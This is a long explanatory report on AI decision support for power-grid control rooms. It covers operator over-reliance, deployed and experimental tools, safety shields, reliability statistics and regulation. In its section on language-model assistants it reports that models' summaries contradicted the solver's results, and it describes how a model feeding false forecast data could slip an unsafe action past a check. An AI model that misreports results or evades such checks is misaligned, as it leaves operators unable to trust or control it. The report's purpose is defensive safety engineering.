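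The operators repeatedly compared forecasts with live measurements, market prices, maintenance schedules and the weather. They told Koster they needed to do this because they were responsible for the decision. The comparison took a lot of time and attention, and software could do part of it by continuously checking the forecast against measurements. But making the comparison also gives operators some protection against a faulty simulation, because a live measurement can contradict a forecast.

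One day in one control room can't show how common these habits are, and Koster did not measure trust, workload or over-reliance on software. TenneT's developers worked closely with operators but also report no such measurements.

### The risk in a "passed" label

Over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong. Marot and colleagues explain why experts are prone to it by distinguishing fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate reasoning. In familiar situations, people mostly accept their intuitions with little deliberation. Operators could accept a persuasive recommendation in much the same way, especially after hundreds of correct ones. Marot and colleagues warn that operators could then gradually lose their skills and be unable to cope when the software fails.

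Experiments with other users support part of this. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that users who trusted an AI assistant more also accepted more wrong advice, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.78 depending on the task. Users with little trust rejected more good advice, with correlations of −0.74 to −0.90. The researchers calculated these figures from averages at each level of trust, which usually gives stronger correlations than individual decisions would. The same pattern is plausible for grid operators, but the size of the effect may be very different because they are trained and answer for the result.

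Giving operators more explanation doesn't necessarily reduce over-reliance. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a conversational assistant with a dashboard, cites earlier studies that associate stronger over-reliance with harder tasks and with more elaborate explanations. A fluent paragraph about why a topology is safe may make an operator less likely to look at the loadings.

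In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), control-room participants who received advice from an RL system tended to rate it as an additional workload. Those who considered the advice more important trusted the system more, reacted faster and perceived more workload. These are correlations, so they don't show that the advice caused the faster reactions.

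It may be better to present the case against each option as well. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call this "evaluative AI", where the software gives evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. They expect it to reduce both over-reliance and unjustified rejection, but they report no trial. In the three-node grid, the screen would show that moving 30 MW costs less, while moving 40 MW tolerates twice as large a forecast error.

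The label can also be more precise. "No overload found in 213 contingencies; stability not tested" takes only a second longer to read than "passed", and it shows the operator what they still need to consider.

Engineers can measure over-reliance by tracking the share of wrong proposals an operator accepts and the share of correct ones the operator rejects. The overall acceptance rate is not enough because it combines correct and wrong proposals. Suppose an operator reviews 200 proposals, of which four are wrong, and accepts 198, including all four wrong ones. The 99 per cent acceptance rate would look like well-founded confidence in a good tool, but the operator accepted 100 per cent of the wrong proposals and rejected about 1 per cent of the correct ones. Since wrong proposals should be rare on the live grid, a training simulator is a better place to measure this. Instructors can plant faulty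 proposals there, such as one based on a model that shows an open switch as closed. Solving some cases without advice would also help operators keep their skills.

### Systems in and near the control room

TenneT's GridOptions is the best-documented example of a tool in use. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes its first version, which covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where solar parks have caused congestion. The tool uses an optimiser rather than a learned policy. The optimiser first runs DC power flows for every permitted topology and each step of the next day, at both N-0 and N-1. It keeps topologies that stay within limits for a long time, then looks for the best sequence of them under different priorities, such as lower loading or fewer switching actions. From the resulting sequences, it selects 20 to 30 plans that differ in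 which substations they change.

PowerFactory, the simulation program that TenneT's operators already use, then runs an AC contingency analysis of the selected plans. The operator sees a table with the worst N-0 and N-1 loading for each hour, the number of substations to change and the number of open busbar couplers. The operator can also open the detailed N-1 results or a diagram of each altered substation before deciding whether to use a plan.

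The first deployment did less than this because computing new plans took too long and a new set every day would have overloaded operators, who need to understand an unfamiliar topology thoroughly before using it. TenneT therefore gave them a fixed shortlist of plans. Each day the software ran only the AC analysis of those plans, and the team reviewed the list with operators at longer intervals, for instance once a month. The drawback is that the best plan for an unusual day may not be on the list.

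Viebahn and colleagues report that simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent, but they left a systematic analysis of many days for a later paper. In October 2025 Koster said the tool was still at an early stage of development. Work on the optimiser continues. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) presents two new algorithms that weigh worst-case N-1 loading against the number of switching actions and the time spent away from the normal topology.

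TenneT has also tried RL on this part of its grid. In *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations* (2022), Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues simulated a day in a near-future scenario with more solar power. Across seven substations, there were about 200 possible single changes, 15,000 pairs and 600,000 combinations of three. The RL agent cleared all the overloads, which a controller that took the best single change at each moment could not do. The agent also produced several solutions for an operator to choose from, each changing two or three substations. The result shows that looking ahead can help, but one simulated day is too little to estimate how often the agent would fail.

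For a September talk at the LF Energy Summit in Berlin, Jendrian (2026) described a more recent tool. Its RL agents use a public model of an extra-high-voltage grid to learn which switching actions to take after a fault. PowSyBl, an open-source grid analysis program, tests each response as part of its security analysis. An operator starts the analysis from a control panel and sees the proposed corrections on a map. Because the agents prepare an action for each contingency, the design would suit having operators approve actions in advance. The programme describes a live demonstration, not a trial at a grid operator.

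| System | What proposes | What checks | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridOptions, TenneT | Optimiser, with a fixed shortlist at first | AC contingency analysis in PowerFactory | Operator | First version in the control room |
| TenneT's RL study | RL agent | Simulated line loadings | Operator, in the planned design | Simulation study |
| Elia Group's topology optimiser | Evolutionary search | AC contingency analysis | Planner | On test at two operators |
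| Jendrian's tool | RL agents | PowSyBl security analysis | Operator | Demonstration on a benchmark grid |

RTE's assistant, as Marot and colleagues describe it, is a design concept rather than a working system. It would combine the control room's separate applications in one interface and give operators recommendations only for tasks that need attention.

A survey by NESO, Great Britain's electricity system operator, found topology-optimisation tools partly developed and in operation at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States. In most cases a support team has to run the simulations and advise the control room. NESO also found that the tools lacked good interfaces for control rooms and were not connected to operators' main monitoring and control systems. It reports cost reductions of up to $100 million from basic tools, and estimates that full automation would cost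 £50–100 million over several years.

The learned controllers here therefore have less direct control over grid switches than the optimisers do. In the systems described in enough detail to tell, a person makes the decision, and the tool that has reached a control room works on the next day's plan rather than on overloads that would trip a line within minutes.

### Language models that call a power-flow program

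A newer kind of assistant puts a language model, the technology behind chatbots, between the operator and the simulation. The operator types a request such as "raise the load at bus 10 to 150 MW and check for overloads", and the language model turns it into commands for a power-flow program, reads the output and writes a summary. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) lists several such assistants, including GridMind from Argonne National Laboratory, which runs power-flow and contingency studies this way.

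This is appealing because Koster's operators had to search through many separate tools by hand. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) takes a first step with software that lets language models call PowSyBl through a standard connection. The paper's requirements for use by transmission operators are a traceable record of each study, role-based access rights, and human oversight.

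Early test results can look better than they are. GridMind's developers tested it on standard grids with 14 to 300 nodes. Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems*, point out that the archived versions of these grids have unlimited transmission capacity. Unless someone adds limits, an outage can't overload a line, so a contingency study on these grids is of little use.

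Tsybina and colleagues built their own assistant from the common elements of published ones and tested it on grids with realistic limits. They ran it with two language models, one from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek, on six tasks of increasing difficulty, with ten attempts at each task. On grids of 100 and 1,000 nodes, the OpenAI version solved the two easiest tasks every time. The DeepSeek version solved the second task every time but the first only half the time.

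The first task was to find every node that could supply an extra load of 100 MW and 10 Mvar. In the failed attempts, the DeepSeek model left out the 10 Mvar of reactive power. It detected the mistake and sent a corrected request, but ordinary code had stored the first results under a label that didn't include reactive power, so the software treated the two requests as identical and returned the old results.

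The third task was an N-1 test around one node after adding a 50 MW load there. Neither version completed it. The OpenAI model processed 50,000 to 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) trying to determine what counts as a contingency, and never sent one to the solver. The DeepSeek model only listed the contingencies it needed to test. A conventional program runs a full N-1 test on a grid of about 100 nodes in a fraction of a second.

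Tsybina and colleagues found that the models' reports could be wrong even when the simulations were correct. When the models added recommendations, such as the cheapest solution, these did not match the solver's numbers. This happened with both models and on every grid that returned results.

The assistant was an early prototype for planning studies, and its developers have already fixed some of the problems with large grids. Better models and more ready-made functions for contingency analysis would probably solve the third task too. But an assistant that skips the check only once in 100 times might still summarize that case as confidently as the others.

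The language model should therefore have no way to issue a verdict or to act without one. An engineer can separate the two in four steps:

1. The language model submits its proposal in a fixed format that lists every switch movement and generator setting.
2. A separate program fetches the latest state estimate and forecast, runs the full contingency list and stores the result. The language model can read this record but can't change it.
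3. The operator's screen takes the verdict and loadings directly from the record. Any text from the language model appears beside them, marked as commentary.
4. The software that sends commands to the grid accepts only an action that exactly matches a passing, unexpired record that the operator has approved.

In the second step, the separate program has to fetch the data itself. If the language model supplied the demand forecast, it could enter 150 MW instead of 160 MW, and the check would approve taking no action because that is safe at 150 MW, even if it is unsafe at 160 MW.

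The fourth step needs an exact match because of errors like the one in the DeepSeek test. If the record's label omitted the amount of redispatch, a pass for moving 30 MW to B could also release a command to move only 10 MW. If one direct line then failed, the other would carry 103 MW instead of 97. The label must therefore cover the complete action, the grid data and the model version. If an operator edits a proposal, the edited version is a new action and needs its own check before anyone can approve it.

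## Showing that the checked controller is reliable enough

Before a grid operator lets a learned controller act, someone has to make a safety argument: an explanation, backed by evidence, of why unsafe actions will rarely get through. Without a check on the controller's actions, this argument would have to cover what a neural network does in every state of the grid, which nobody can work out by reading its weights. If every action has to pass a simulation check first, the argument depends mostly on a grid model, a set of limits and a fallback, all of which engineers can inspect and test separately.

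### Run-time assurance and the Simplex architecture

Control engineers divided the work in this way long before they used neural networks. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which lets engineers upgrade a running system's software without risking a failure from a bug in the new version. Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes how a complex, high-performance controller normally runs the system while a simple, thoroughly verified one stands by. A decision module monitors the system's state and switches controllers before the system leaves the states from which the simple controller can recover it. One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777, which backs up its sophisticated flight controls with a secondary controller based on those of the older 747.

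The general method is called run-time assurance because the assurance comes from monitoring the system while it runs. The standards body ASTM International has published a standard practice, F3269, for using it in aircraft. With this method, the complex controller needs testing mainly for performance, and the two simpler parts get the most demanding verification.

A shield on a power grid follows the Simplex design but does not fully meet two of its requirements. Simplex relies on a backup controller that engineers have shown can return the system to safety, whereas the shield's backup action, "do nothing", cannot clear an overload. The decision module should also be small enough to verify thoroughly, but on a grid it includes a state estimator, a power-flow solver and a database of thousands of lines and switches.

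### Four premises and their evidence

The safety argument for a checked controller has four premises: the grid model is accurate enough, the contingency list is complete, no action can bypass the check, and the fallback is safe. If all four hold, no action the controller takes will push the grid past the tested limits, either immediately or after a listed fault. Stability and anything else the check doesn't cover need a separate argument.

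A model is accurate enough if its errors stay smaller than the margin. The main evidence is a comparison of predicted and measured loadings on each line that could reach its limit. Ten days of five-minute readings give 2,880 comparisons per line, but if the weather was mild throughout, they provide little evidence of the model's accuracy in a heatwave. The N-1 predictions are harder to test, because a predicted loading of 97 per cent after the loss of a line can be checked against a measurement only if that line fails. Engineers should therefore compare the flows after every real outage with the last prediction made before it.

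No test can prove that a contingency list is complete, but engineers can compare it with the register of protection relays, as the Ernestinovo case suggests, and with the record of past outages. If three of the last 200 unplanned outages were missing from the list, it missed 1.5 per cent of them, and each of the three needs an explanation. FERC and ERO Enterprise's *Real-time Assessments* (2021), a presentation by the US federal energy regulator and the bodies that oversee grid reliability in North America, includes questions for operators about how they verify and validate their contingencies and whether neighbouring operators understand what they should do when notified.

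Evidence that nothing can bypass the check comes from the design of the computer network and from attempts to break it. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in the US and six other countries, covers computers that control physical equipment. It lists bypassing safety processes as a risk and recommends designs in which the control network sends data out to the AI system without giving that system lasting access to the network.

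An advisory tool fits that design easily, but a controller that issues commands needs some access to the control system. The checking software should therefore control the command path, and the policy's computer should hold no credentials for the switches. Testers can then send an altered action, an expired approval and a command with no approval, and stop the check halfway through a run. None of these tests should move a switch. CISA also recommends logging AI systems under an identity distinct from other machines and users, which lets an auditor match each command with a passing check result.

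Engineers need to simulate the fallback in the states where the shield would use it, and they also need to run drills. CISA asks for mechanisms that return control to conventional automation or to people, but returning to manual control is safe only if someone on shift can still do the work.

A failure of any of the first three premises can let an unsafe action through. Suppose the check misses 0.5 per cent of the policy's unsafe proposals because of model errors and 0.4 per cent because of gaps in the list, and another 0.1 per cent bypass the check. At most 1 per cent then get through. Adding the figures gives a valid upper limit whether or not the causes are independent, but each figure has to come from unsafe actions that the policy actually proposes.

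### A risk sum and its weak point

A simple formula turns these rates into a yearly total:

unsafe actions a year = decisions a year × share of proposals that are unsafe × share of unsafe proposals that the check misses

At 105,120 five-minute decisions a year, one unsafe proposal in 1,000 gives about 105 unsafe proposals. If the check misses 1 per cent of them, about one unsafe action a year reaches the grid. (All these rates are illustrative.)

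The last factor is where such sums usually go wrong. Suppose the check misses 1 per cent of unsafe actions in ordinary states and 20 per cent in unusual ones, for instance when several lines are out and the state estimate is poor. If unusual states make up 1 per cent of the year, a test on randomly chosen moments gives an average miss rate of

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20% = 1.19%

That average still gives little more than one unsafe action a year. But unusual states are rare in the training data too, so the policy probably makes most of its mistakes in those states. If all its unsafe proposals come from them, the relevant miss rate is 20 per cent, and about 21 unsafe actions a year reach the grid. If half of the unsafe proposals come from unusual states, the total is about 11.

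The policy and the check are the same in every version of this calculation, so the total changes only because their errors coincide to different degrees. Multiplying two separately measured rates assumes that the check is no more likely to fail when the policy has erred. There is good reason to doubt this, because a wrong switch status or a shared simulator can cause errors in both.

Engineers should therefore measure the miss rate on the policy's own unsafe proposals, using a more detailed model or later measurements to decide which ones were unsafe. Live operation produces these cases too slowly, at only about 105 a year with one or two expected misses, so most of them have to come from stress tests.

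An operator's review is no more independent than the check. If an operator catches half of all faulty proposals in training, their review would halve the yearly total only if they also caught half of the faulty proposals that pass the check. These are probably the hardest to spot, because their predicted loadings look normal.

The fallback can also cause unsafe outcomes. In the example, the check blocks 104 unsafe proposals a year. If the fallback breaks a limit in 5 per cent of those cases, it adds about five unsafe outcomes a year, which is more than the misses cause.

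False alarms also matter. CISA advises operators to compare an AI system's false positives with its true positives, and the same comparison is useful for the check. If the check correctly judges 99 per cent of safe proposals and 99 per cent of unsafe ones, it blocks about 1,050 safe proposals a year and 104 unsafe ones, so about ten in every eleven blocks are mistakes. Operators who see mostly mistaken blocks every week may start to override the check.

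The sum should also count N-0 and N-1 violations separately. Suppose each of the 21 unsafe actions leaves the grid insecure for one hour against the loss of a particular line, and that line fails once a year on average. If the failures come at random times, the line will fail during an insecure hour about once in 417 years (8,760 hours divided by 21). This estimate is optimistic, because storms make lines fail and put the grid in unusual states at the same time. An action that overloads a line immediately can cause harm without any other line failing.

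### What a test without failures proves

Let p be the true chance of failure in one test. The chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5 per cent for some value of p, then n successes are good evidence that the true rate is lower. The highest failure rate that the tests leave open, at 95 per cent confidence, is therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 tests, this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9 per cent. To find how many tests a given target needs, the formula becomes

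n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, n is 2,995. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of tests.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Malik's two-level controller survived 20 stress episodes, which puts this result in the second row. If a real grid had 20 comparable outages a year, a failure rate of 14 per cent would mean almost three failures a year. For results without a stated number of episodes, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* gives a default of five, so failure rates of up to 45 per cent remain possible.

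A single failure raises the number of tests needed for the 0.1 per cent target to about 4,740. If the engineers fix the fault and retrain the policy, they have a different program and must start counting tests again from zero.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Running one scenario ten times with the same random seed gives almost no more evidence than running it once. If the simulator has a wrong line reactance, 2,995 successes on it don't establish the failure rate on the real grid.

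A model can have high overall accuracy and still miss many of the nodes that are at risk. Dziho (2026) trained a model to predict which nodes of a 180-node distribution grid had voltages at risk, and described it in *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for Texas RE, which enforces reliability standards in Texas. The model was right for 38 of 45 test nodes, or 84 per cent, but it missed five of the 21 that were at risk. That is a miss rate of 24 per cent, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 47 per cent. Dziho presents the model as a proof of concept, built from one snapshot and no contingencies. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about replacing the power-flow calculation with a learned classifier.

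Engineers can't establish very low failure rates just by running more tests. To show that at most one of the 105,120 decisions in a year is unsafe, they would need about 315,000 independent tests drawn from normal operation. If the policy acts only in the 1 per cent of intervals when the grid is under stress, it makes 1,051 decisions a year, and about 3,150 tests in stressed states are enough. But to show directly that the controller causes no more than one blackout in 100 years, an operator would have to run it for about 300 years without a blackout.

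The safety argument therefore has to rest mainly on the four premises. Several of them can be tested with far more evidence than blackouts provide, since every five-minute interval adds data on the model's accuracy.

### From replay to live operation

CISA recommends testing an AI system first on infrastructure built for testing, then on more realistic non-production systems connected to real control hardware, and only then in production. For a grid controller, this suggests testing in stages that each expose the grid to slightly more risk than the last.

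Engineers first replay past cases by feeding the policy and the check with data from earlier days and comparing the results with what happened. They need the data as the control room had it at the time, including the errors, because a replay of January 2021 with a corrected model could flag the danger at Ernestinovo that the model and contingency list in use that day would have missed. Once the policy chooses a different action from the one the dispatchers took, the recorded measurements no longer apply, and engineers have to simulate the rest of the day.

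Targeted stress tests then cover cases missing from the historical record. Testers can give the check a wrong switch status, old data or a bad forecast. They can also take out two lines at once, delay a command or make the solver fail. A second, more detailed model should stand in for the real grid to reveal errors in the model the check uses. Testers should report missed unsafe actions, mistaken blocks and failures of the fallback separately, because the risk sum includes all three.

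In shadow running, the controller proposes actions but nobody carries them out. This tests the data links, the timing and the predictions for the actions dispatchers actually take. It can't test how the grid would respond to the controller's proposals, or how the policy would perform in states created by its own earlier actions.

A year of shadow running may cover few distinct stressful conditions. If 1 per cent of its intervals are stressful, these may all fall within a few dozen days and resemble one another. An event that occurs once every five years on average has only an 18 per cent chance of occurring during the trial.

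The next stage gives the controller limited authority. It might propose reversible actions at one substation when the grid has spare capacity, with an operator approving each one. CISA advises operators to limit an AI system's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. This stage is slow because a controller that acts once a day needs 300 days without an unsafe action to rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent, and success in summer provides little evidence about winter.

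Monitoring continues for as long as the controller is in use. CISA mentions statistical process control, a method from manufacturing that raises an alarm when a value leaves its expected range. Suppose prediction errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The average of 100 independent errors should almost always lie within 3 × 3/√100 = 0.9 points of zero. An average of 1.5 points calls for an investigation, even if every error was smaller than a 5-point margin.

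Operators can monitor the number of blocked actions in the same way. If ten separate incidents a week are normal, random variation is about √10, or three, so a week with 25 is very unlikely to be chance. CISA also wants operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. They can agree on these more easily before the controller is in use than during a busy week when it seems helpful.

After a change, engineers have to decide which evidence still applies. Retraining the policy doesn't affect the evidence about the model and the contingency list, but the new policy may propose unsafe actions where the check is weak, so engineers have to measure both the error rate and the miss rate again. A new line, a new solver version or a changed relay setting affects the check itself, so they have to rerun the replay and stress tests. They also need to test on a regular schedule, because demand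 and generation can move away from the training data even when nobody changes the software. CISA calls this model drift.

### Formal verification of neural networks

A very small network shows how formal verification can cover every input in a stated range. In the three-node grid, the controller has to move at least 2D − 300 megawatts to B when demand is D megawatts. Suppose a network with a single neuron computes the amount as

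S = 1.9 × max(0, D − 149)

The network's output is zero when demand is below 149 MW and linear in demand above that, so a proof has to cover only two cases. Below 149 MW, the grid needs no redispatch, so zero is enough. Above 149 MW, the network moves 16.9 − 0.1D megawatts more than necessary, where D is demand in megawatts. This margin is positive below 169 MW and reaches zero at 169 MW. The network therefore passes at every demand up to 169 MW, including values nobody tested, and fails above that.

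Each neuron of this type can double the number of cases, so 50 neurons can produce up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Solvers can rule out most cases without checking each one, but the growth still limits how large a network engineers can verify.

Published proofs for power systems cover fairly small grids. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2021) studies neural networks that classify operating points as secure or insecure. It uses mixed-integer linear programming to find ranges of inputs over which the classification cannot change. This optimisation method handles both yes-or-no choices and continuous quantities. The test grids had 9, 14 and 162 nodes.

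Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, applied the method to neural networks that predict the cheapest generation schedule under DC power flow. For grids of up to 300 nodes, they calculated the worst limit violation each network could cause anywhere in its input range. These violations were up to about ten times as bad as the worst found by ordinary sampling. This is strong evidence that a neural network with good test results can still make rare errors that the tests missed.

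These proofs concern a network that makes one prediction, whereas a grid policy makes a long series of decisions that affect one another. The French grid is also far larger than any of these test grids.

The proofs also depend on the grid equations. If line A–B is out of service in the three-node grid, the surviving direct line carries D − S after a fault. At a demand of 165 MW, the verified network moves 30.4 MW, so the line carries 134.6 MW. The proof is still correct for the grid it describes, but, like the simulation check, it assumes that the grid model is accurate. Verification is therefore most useful as an addition to that check, for instance to prove that a policy never proposes opening a particular line.

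### What the rules require

In North America, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for grid operators. NERC's *TOP-001-6* requires each transmission operator to ensure that a real-time assessment takes place at least once every 30 minutes. (NERC revises its standards, so a builder has to confirm which version is in force.)

A Real-time Assessment covers both the present state of the grid and its state after possible contingencies, as defined in *Documenting Real-time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020) by ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies. ReliabilityFirst describes it as a human assessment of results from the state estimator and contingency analysis, along with other information. On that reading, a "passed" result from a program would not by itself fulfil the duty to perform the assessment.

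The 30-minute rule requires the operator to assess the state of the grid, which is close to a simulation check, but it does not mention simulating an action before taking it. A controller with a five-minute cycle could act up to six times between two assessments while the operator still complies.

Other requirements in *TOP-001-6* affect how an operator would run the controller:

- If monitoring or an assessment shows that the grid has exceeded an operating limit, the operator has to start its plan for correcting this.
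- If two sources give different operating limits, the operator has to use the more restrictive one.
- The operator has to notify its reliability coordinator and affected neighbours of planned outages of its monitoring and assessment tools, and of unplanned ones lasting 30 minutes or more.
- Control-room staff need the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of those tools.

The last two would probably apply to a check that shares its state estimator and contingency analysis with the control room. An engineer installing an update could not simply switch these tools off, the way the MISO analyst switched off the five-minute trigger in 2003.

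The rules allow for occasional tool failures. NERC's *TOP-001-3 R13 and IRO-008-2 R4 Real-Time Assessments*, a guidance document for an earlier version of the standard, gives examples of how to complete an assessment after losing the contingency analysis or the whole energy management system. FERC and ERO Enterprise suggest deciding in advance when to start the alternative procedure, for example after 10 or 15 minutes. People can work without the usual tools for that long, but a controller that acts every five minutes needs a stricter rule that bars any action without a current check.

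NERC has so far issued only guidance on AI. Its 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations imposes no requirements. In the Texas RE presentation, Dziho advises having people review AI recommendations and fitting AI into the existing NERC standards, including those on cybersecurity. Texas RE rates AI as a moderate risk in its region, but this rating also covers the growth in electricity demand from data centres, so it does not measure the risk of learned controllers specifically.

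The European Union's System Operation Guideline, Regulation 2017/1485, is stricter on timing. Each transmission operator must run a contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes in real-time operation, and prepare and activate remedial actions based on the results. When an action affects other operators, the operators involved must assess its impact together. Operators must also consider the risk of a failure or short circuit caused by a topology change when they select a remedial action.

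That last duty comes closest to requiring a check of the proposed action, though the guideline does not require simulating each one. The guideline also exempts switching sequences from the N-1 criterion, so a check that tests every intermediate state of a sequence does more than the law requires.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to be used as safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. A recital describes such components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or the health and safety of people and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. There is a good case that a controller that clears overloads by itself fits this description, and a weaker case for a planning tool that looks for cheaper schedules but leaves the decision to a person. Because the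 classification depends on the intended use, the same neural network could be high-risk in one application and not in another.

For high-risk systems, the Act requires risk management, logging, human oversight, and an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The people overseeing the system must be able to override it and must be aware that they may rely on it too much. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness, which a shield with a tested fallback could help provide. These duties were due to apply to electricity supply in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

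In the United States, the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from NIST, the national standards institute, is voluntary. It recommends that organisations demonstrate before deployment that a system is safe, that the remaining risk is within their tolerance, and that the system can fail safely when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. It also recommends assigning responsibility for switching off a system that misbehaves. The CISA principles, which are also guidance, add that international technical standards for AI mostly address office and business computing, and that AI systems may fall short of the safety standards for critical infrastructure.

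None of these texts explicitly requires a simulation check of each action. An operator could meet the 15- or 30-minute duty with its existing tools and connect a policy whose actions go unchecked between the required checks, but it would then struggle to show that it had managed the risk.

The rules and guidance are clearer about who is responsible for the result. NERC's standards require the transmission operator to act to maintain reliability and to be able to produce evidence that it did, such as dated logs. The European guideline likewise places its duties on the transmission operator. The AI Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A grid operator that builds its own controller has both roles. CISA holds humans responsible for functional safety. A contract may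 let the operator recover money from a software supplier after a wrong action, but it does not transfer the duty to keep the grid secure.
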